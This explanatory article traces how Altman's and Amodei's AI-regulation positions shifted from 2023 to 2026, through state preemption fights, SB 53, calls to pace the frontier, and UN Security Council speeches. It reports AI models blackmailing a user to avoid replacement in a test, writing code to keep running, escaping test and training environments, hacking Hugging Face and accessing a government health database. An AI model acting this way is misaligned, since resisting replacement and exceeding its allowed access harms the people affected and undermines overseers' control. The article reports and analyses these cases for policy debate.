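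Altman had also wanted the government to write safety standards and set tests that a model must pass. In 2025 he thought the industry should work out the standards, and a government body could adopt them later. Senator Maria Cantwell asked all four witnesses whether the country needed NIST, the federal measurement agency, to set standards. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three said yes.

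Altman's third proposal in 2023 was for compulsory audits by independent experts. In 2025, Senator John Hickenlooper asked him only about voluntary outside evaluations. Altman agreed that they were valuable and said OpenAI already used them. He did not bring up an international authority. He wanted the whole world to use American technology, from chips to applications like ChatGPT, to give the United States influence abroad.

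Goldman noticed that Altman rarely referred to AI safety. Altman did discuss some risks when senators raised them, including chatbots as companions for children, deepfakes, privacy and how fast jobs might change. He came closest to the fears of 2023 when Senator John Fetterman asked about the "singularity", the idea that AI could start improving itself very quickly. Altman replied that AI would begin helping to create its own successors and that people should approach this "with humility and some caution", but he proposed no policy for it.

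Altman gave a reason for the change when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough. He said it was not and that some policy was good, but he had become more afraid of regulation going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works". His most concrete example was Europe, where the approval process often delayed OpenAI's new products by months. These delays matter, but they are minor compared with the harm he had described to senators in 2023, and he did not explain why the earlier danger now called for less oversight.

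He also told Schatz that people want AI to be like an aeroplane, which they can board without testing its safety themselves. Passengers can do that because a government agency certifies the aircraft first. In 2023 Altman had cited air travel in support of licensing.

Senator Cynthia Lummis asked Altman about a patchwork of state laws. He said that fifty sets of rules would be "quite burdensome" and that he preferred one "light touch" federal framework. Cruz then asked if he would support a ten-year "learning period" during which states could not pass comprehensive AI laws, or some other form of preemption. Altman said he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that a single federal approach "sounds great to me". Within days, House Republicans proposed a ten-year bar.

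### The ten-year bar

The House passed Trump's large tax and spending bill on 22 May. One provision would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models and automated decisions, with some exceptions. Republicans were using a budget procedure that let them pass the bill without Democratic votes, but the procedure excludes measures that have little to do with federal money. Quartz reported in June that the AI provision might fail for that reason. Senate Republicans tried to avoid the problem by tying the provision to broadband funding.

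Amodei criticized the ban on state AI laws in the New York Times on 5 June. According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO: GOP AI regulation proposal ‘too blunt’*, he accepted that a patchwork of state laws could be burdensome and might hurt the country in its competition with China. But he objected to the ban's length, writing that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off." He also objected that the ban would leave states unable to act, with "no national policy as a backstop".

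Amodei cited test results as reasons for concern. In one test, a Claude model had access to a user's emails, which showed that he was having an affair. When the user told the model he planned to replace it, it threatened to send the evidence to his wife unless he changed his plans. Amodei also cited a test in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote code to keep itself running, and a finding that Google's Gemini was close to being able to help with cyberattacks, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency, argues against Trump bill’s decade-long state regulatory freeze*. He compared these tests to wind tunnel trials, which expose an aircraft's defects before anyone flies in it.

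Two of the three examples concern loss of control, which Amodei had told the Senate in 2023 was too abstract to approach directly. The examples are less abstract, but in the blackmail case Anthropic's researchers had invented the company and the affair, and built the scenario so that the model could either blackmail the man or accept its replacement. The result shows that a model will sometimes do something its developers never wanted, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Amodei's wind tunnel comparison is fair on that point, since engineers also test aircraft in conditions they hope pilots will never face.

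Instead of a bar on state AI laws, Amodei wanted a federal law requiring the largest developers to publish how they test their models, how they plan to address serious risks, and what steps they took before release. He thought state laws should be equally narrow and that a national transparency standard could supersede them if Congress adopted one. He therefore accepted preemption, but only in exchange for a binding federal rule, whereas OpenAI's March proposal called for preemption in exchange for voluntary cooperation.

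A month later, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) filled in the details. It suggested limiting the rule to companies with, for example, about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in yearly spending on research or equipment. These companies would have to publish a safety plan and a summary of their tests, and lying about compliance would be illegal. The plans would cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, as well as loss of control.

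This proposal would not have let the government stop a release. Anthropic warned that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because testing methods go out of date within months. In 2023 Amodei had asked for compulsory tests and a power to recall models, so he too had retreated, though less far than Altman. He also explained his reasons more fully, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Most policymakers also saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology, and measures such as transparency "felt like all that was possible". By 2026 he considered the risks definite enough for binding rules.

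The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the bar on state AI laws. *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*, from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, had quoted Amodei's article, but he was one of many opponents. Forty state attorneys general and a group of Republican governors had also objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, abandoned it, and then helped lead the effort to remove the bar.

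### California's SB 53

The vote left California free to try again after the veto of SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener, who had written that bill, introduced a milder one, SB 53. It requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation.

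In a letter to Newsom on 12 August that did not name SB 53, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI. OpenAI had done both. It warned that state rules could hinder AI as California's environmental law had hindered housing construction, and that Chinese companies would ignore the rules. It also wanted exemptions for small developers, which SB 53 largely provided.

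Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, and KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The final law lets California accept some federal standards in place of its own incident reporting, which partly meets OpenAI's request. Anthropic argued in December that the law mostly formalised what responsible developers already did, and that its value was in stopping them from quietly dropping those practices when competition increased. The company again called for a federal version.

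### Preemption after the vote

Late in 2025, supporters of preemption tried and failed to add it to the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Under the order, states whose laws the administration considered onerous could also lose some broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law. As OpenAI had implied in its March footnote, an executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the states' rules would stay in force unless a court or Congress acted.

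States kept legislating. By Amodei's account, Anthropic helped to pass New York's RAISE Act and SB 53, and in early 2026 it supported a similar bill in Illinois, SB 315. *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws without setting federal standards* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company urged Congress not to block state laws until it had set a federal standard. Anthropic needed Trump's support for the legislative proposal it had released that month, but earlier in the year the government had put it on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Reuters saw signs that the dispute was easing.

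### Was Anthropic using fear to capture regulation?

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming. On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, responded on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

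Amodei replied a week later in a statement on Anthropic's website. He listed where the company agreed with the administration, including its support for much of the AI Action Plan and a defence contract worth up to $200 million. He pointed out that SB 53 exempted smaller companies. He added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them.

Sacks's claim about responsibility is wrong. OpenAI counted about 1,000 AI bills moving through state legislatures in 2025, many of them on matters such as deepfakes and hiring, which were not Anthropic's main concern. Wiener began his campaign before Anthropic supported it, and the company endorsed SB 53 less than a week before the legislature passed the bill.

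If the goal was regulatory capture, SB 53 is a poor tool for keeping out smaller rivals, because it exempts them and mainly requires documents from other companies. But Anthropic did have something to gain. It said the safety plan in its transparency proposal was similar to its existing policy, so complying with such a law would cost Anthropic less than it would cost a large competitor with no plan. Stricter chip controls would also hold back Chinese companies that sell cheaper models. These advantages don't show that the warnings were insincere, and the rules Anthropic proposed would also apply to Anthropic.

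The objection became stronger in June 2026, when Amodei proposed letting the government block the release of dangerous models, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. Officials who abused this power could seriously harm a competitor, a problem Altman's licensing plan had also raised three years earlier. Amodei asked for protections against favouritism and for the power to be limited to four specific risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) still predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to "lock in its own dominance".

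In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). It began with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It favours a single national framework and opposes candidates who want strict state laws. In September Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to federal filings. These donations were personal and did not come from OpenAI.

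In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards. Fortune described the group as opposing super PACs backed by OpenAI's investors. The people Amodei thanked for comments on his June essay included Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead the group. In the essay, Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for Anthropic's legislative proposals.

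Anthropic was therefore spending heavily to influence the rules for its own industry, as Sacks suspected. People with a stake in OpenAI were doing the same, and had committed several times as much to prevent the state laws that Anthropic supported.

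## 2026: both leaders ask for slower development

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on AI dangers, including loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and serious economic disruption. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* lists some of the worst possibilities he has described, such as swarms of armed drones that decide whom to kill and a global dictatorship that can see everything anyone does. Biological weapons still worried him most. He was cautious about remedies. According to the legal publication Lawfare, he wanted regulation to spare smaller companies and wrote that an honest search for danger could also find "evidence of a lack of danger".

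Eight months later he asked the whole industry to slow down.

### Amodei's case for pacing

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He distinguished this "pacing" from a halt. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

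Amodei gave two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors. He wrote that this was the main reason AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, and that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. Six days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had expressed similar concerns in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) and called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

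The second reason was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Amodei accepted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast assumes that agents will become more capable but behave no better. Developers will presumably fix some of the faults they found in July, but Amodei argues that they need time to do so.

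He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models cheat, deceive and attack computers, so researchers can now study these faults. Amodei thought even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. This argument at least explains why he has emphasized loss of control more since his Senate testimony.

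His plan has three steps, which governments and companies need not take in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, meaning outside inspectors, the kind of access its own employees have. They check that the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
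2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and look for ways to verify that everyone complies.

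The other two steps depend on the first, because a promise to go slowly is worth little if nobody outside the company can see what it is training.

The third step is the hardest to achieve. It softens the entente strategy of 2024, which offered adversaries terms only after they had fallen behind. But Amodei wanted the slowdown to preserve the American lead, and he still wanted export controls on chips. China would therefore have to slow down while behind and while the United States was denying it chips. It might agree if its leaders feared losing control of their own systems, but they would have good reason to distrust the offer.

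The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects to the second step for the opposite reason, arguing that a group of democracies is too narrow for a danger of this size. The institute wants a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations, to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

### Two speeches to the Security Council

On the afternoon of 23 September, Altman and Amodei both addressed a ministerial meeting of the UN Security Council. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, had invited them. The meeting was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

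Yoshua Bengio, who had testified beside Amodei in 2023, spoke first and named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. Altman then told the Council that he largely agreed but saw two main dangers: losing control of the future to AI, and AI putting too much power in too few hands (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Amodei, speaking by video, named misuse and loss of control.

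Each man therefore left out one of Bengio's three threats, and these omissions fit their records. Amodei has put biological misuse first since 2023, and Altman has written about who will control AI since 2024. They differ only in emphasis, though. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that both men also asked countries to keep AI's power from concentrating in one company or state.

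In a larger change, both leaders now put loss of control among the main dangers of AI. Altman did not mention it in May 2023 when a senator asked about his worst fear. In 2026 he told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole".

Altman asked for common standards for testing what models can do, assessing their risks and keeping people in charge, so that countries could compare evidence and check compliance. He did not want the standards to entrench the leading companies. He also asked for fast reporting of AI incidents and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to share newly found weaknesses.

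That same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that one of OpenAI's agents had accessed a government database of health statistics, an example of why reporting is needed. Australia learned of the access only months after it happened, according to a headline in The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

Altman also told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. Taken literally, this would rule out training any model that might conceivably cause a catastrophe. His practical test was looser: a company should not train a model unless it can make a strong case that the model will stay under human control. Someone would have to judge whether that case was strong enough. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio offered an answer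 at the meeting by asking for licensing of frontier AI. Altman had proposed licences to the Senate in 2023, but in 2025 he told it that government approval before release would be disastrous.

Amodei wanted countries to begin with narrow agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for common tests for misuse and loss of control, and for ways to assess frontier models and verify promises about them. Like Altman, he wanted a system for reporting serious incidents. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports both men's requests.

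Countries could easily agree to the proposed ban because most of it already exists. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members from developing or producing such weapons by any method, and a 2004 Security Council resolution requires every state to outlaw them for private groups. The convention has no inspectors, and talks on adding them collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. A ban that mentions AI would have the same weakness unless countries also agreed to Amodei's second request, for verification. The ban might still be useful as a first agreement between governments that distrust each other.

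Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, objected to the way other speakers described the danger, although his company had been the victim in July. He warned that fear and science-fiction imagery should not drive decisions about AI. He saw the biggest risk as "asymmetry" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted more open-source AI to spread the technology, and suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do. Openness would help with the concentration of power but make misuse harder to stop.

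### What governments answered

The United States refused. The day before, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to build "new global governance", and instead offered allies a share in the benefits. Gold (2026) observed in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from Xi Jinping.

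Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, accepted the executives' warnings. He argued that they had admitted they could not prevent a disaster by themselves, and added, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He promised to put AI at the centre of the G20 group of large economies when Britain leads it in 2027, and to seek a single set of global safety standards.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported shared governance, but the concentration of power that worried China was American. He called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against major powers that use their lead in it to pursue "digital hegemony". According to *中方强调AI发展不应政治化* (2026), from the Chinese outlet Jiemian News (界面新闻), he also criticised exclusive "small circles" in technology, a description that fits Amodei's coalition of democracies fairly well.

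The Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States has a veto, so a global regime had no chance there in September. Both men's request for incident reporting made more progress. During Xi's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments took steps towards a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei later welcomed. A hotline lets each side explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack, but it does not slow AI development.

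In October Altman reportedly said that he would still prefer something stronger, an international body like the IAEA, which OpenAI first proposed in 2023. He and Pachocki have also written that they want an international organisation able to slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Kratsios had already ruled out that kind of institution.

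### Two plans on one day

On 30 November both companies published more detailed proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined an American law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI.

The newest idea is a speed limit, which would require a company that finishes a frontier model to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei proposed a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

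If each generation of models took 120 days to build and could not begin without the one before, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and a 90-day wait by 75%. If AI cut the building time to 30 days, the 90-day wait would quadruple the cycle, from 30 days to 120. The rule would therefore affect slow development much less than the runaway kind that Amodei fears. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models during the wait.

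In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They argued that good intentions in the machine are not enough, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

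In 2023 Altman and Brockman argued that nobody could safely stop superintelligence. In 2026 they wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control to it, and that every frontier company should make the same commitment.

To measure progress they suggested perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next, then:

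perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

Lower scores are better. A model that always gives the right piece a one-in-ten chance scores 10, and one that always gives it a one-in-five chance scores 5.

For regulators, perplexity has an advantage over the list of capabilities that Altman preferred in 2023, because developers can track perplexity throughout training and roughly predict it beforehand.

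However, perplexity is a poor measure of danger. Scores depend on the test passage and on how a model divides text into pieces, so companies would need to agree on both, and a model that has already seen the passage will look better than it is. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model can do with tools, with more time to reason, or as one of a group of agents. Nor does it provide an obvious way to compare models with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small models predicted the next piece of text better than humans, despite being far less capable at most other things.

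Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that Altman and Brockman's post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if one did not. They wrote only that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That fairly describes the current text, though a requirement to prove safeguards could stop a company if someone outside the company judged the proof.

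Amodei's proposal is closer to a law, but he too called it an "early outline". Legislators would have to define what counts as using a model to improve its successor. That will be difficult at a company like Anthropic, where AI writes most of the code. Pacing the frontier also requires someone to choose an acceptable rate of progress and a way to measure it.

The two plans could work together. Amodei's speed limit restricts how soon a company can use each model to build the next, and OpenAI's thresholds set the points at which the company must prove that it is ready before going further.

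### Critics and the companies' record

Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, welcomed Amodei's September essay, but Dave Karpf did not. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. The argument that a slower race would suit the leader is a new version of the regulatory capture charge from 2025.

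Amodei and Altman would answer that they had asked for outside control. Both told the Security Council that a few companies should not make these decisions alone, and Amodei wanted governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Karpf's criticism still applies to what the companies are doing now, because they chose their own measures and can abandon them.

ABC News noted that both companies had also released new models in the week or so since their first calls to pace the frontier. This looks bad but does not prove much, because a model released in September was probably finished or nearly finished when Amodei wrote, and pacing concerns how quickly companies build more capable systems. The releases do show that neither company thought the danger serious enough to hold back a model that was ready.

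There is also some evidence of restraint. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that this had "a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and has begun working with embedded evaluators. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced these measures, which suggests investors did not expect them to cost much.

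The public knows about both delays mainly because the companies announced them. Outsiders cannot tell how much faster either company would otherwise have moved, or whether it had practical reasons to wait. Evaluators with enough access could eventually answer both questions, if the companies let them publish their findings.

On 18 November, a harsher statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included Max Tegmark, who had attacked the entente strategy two years earlier, as well as people who want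 AI to develop faster.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei replied to this kind of criticism. He admitted that a leading company speeds up the whole field, but argued that it can also push its rivals towards safer practices, partly because they compete for the same recruits. He wrote that Anthropic had given up revenue and parts of its lead for safety, and would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The November delay partly supports him, but it was a single decision, whereas the commitments Anthropic dropped in February were standing rules that outsiders could have held it to.

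### The White House Accord and the cryptography statement

The Trump administration rejected global rules but accepted voluntary ones at home. On 29 September, six days after the Security Council meeting, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, not only for the far more capable systems that OpenAI means by the word. Amodei wrote that the Accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

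In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These commitments could give officials a better view of what companies are building, but they don't limit how capable a model may become or how quickly. They are also voluntary, so a company can break them without breaking the law.

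On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The discovery made the question of pace more concrete. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) said that the companies had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and said the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own move to those standards to the first half of 2027.

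This was close to the private sharing of weaknesses that Altman had requested at the UN. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Because the algorithms have not been publicly named, everyone else has to rely on the companies and the governments they told.

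The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In their joint statement, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.
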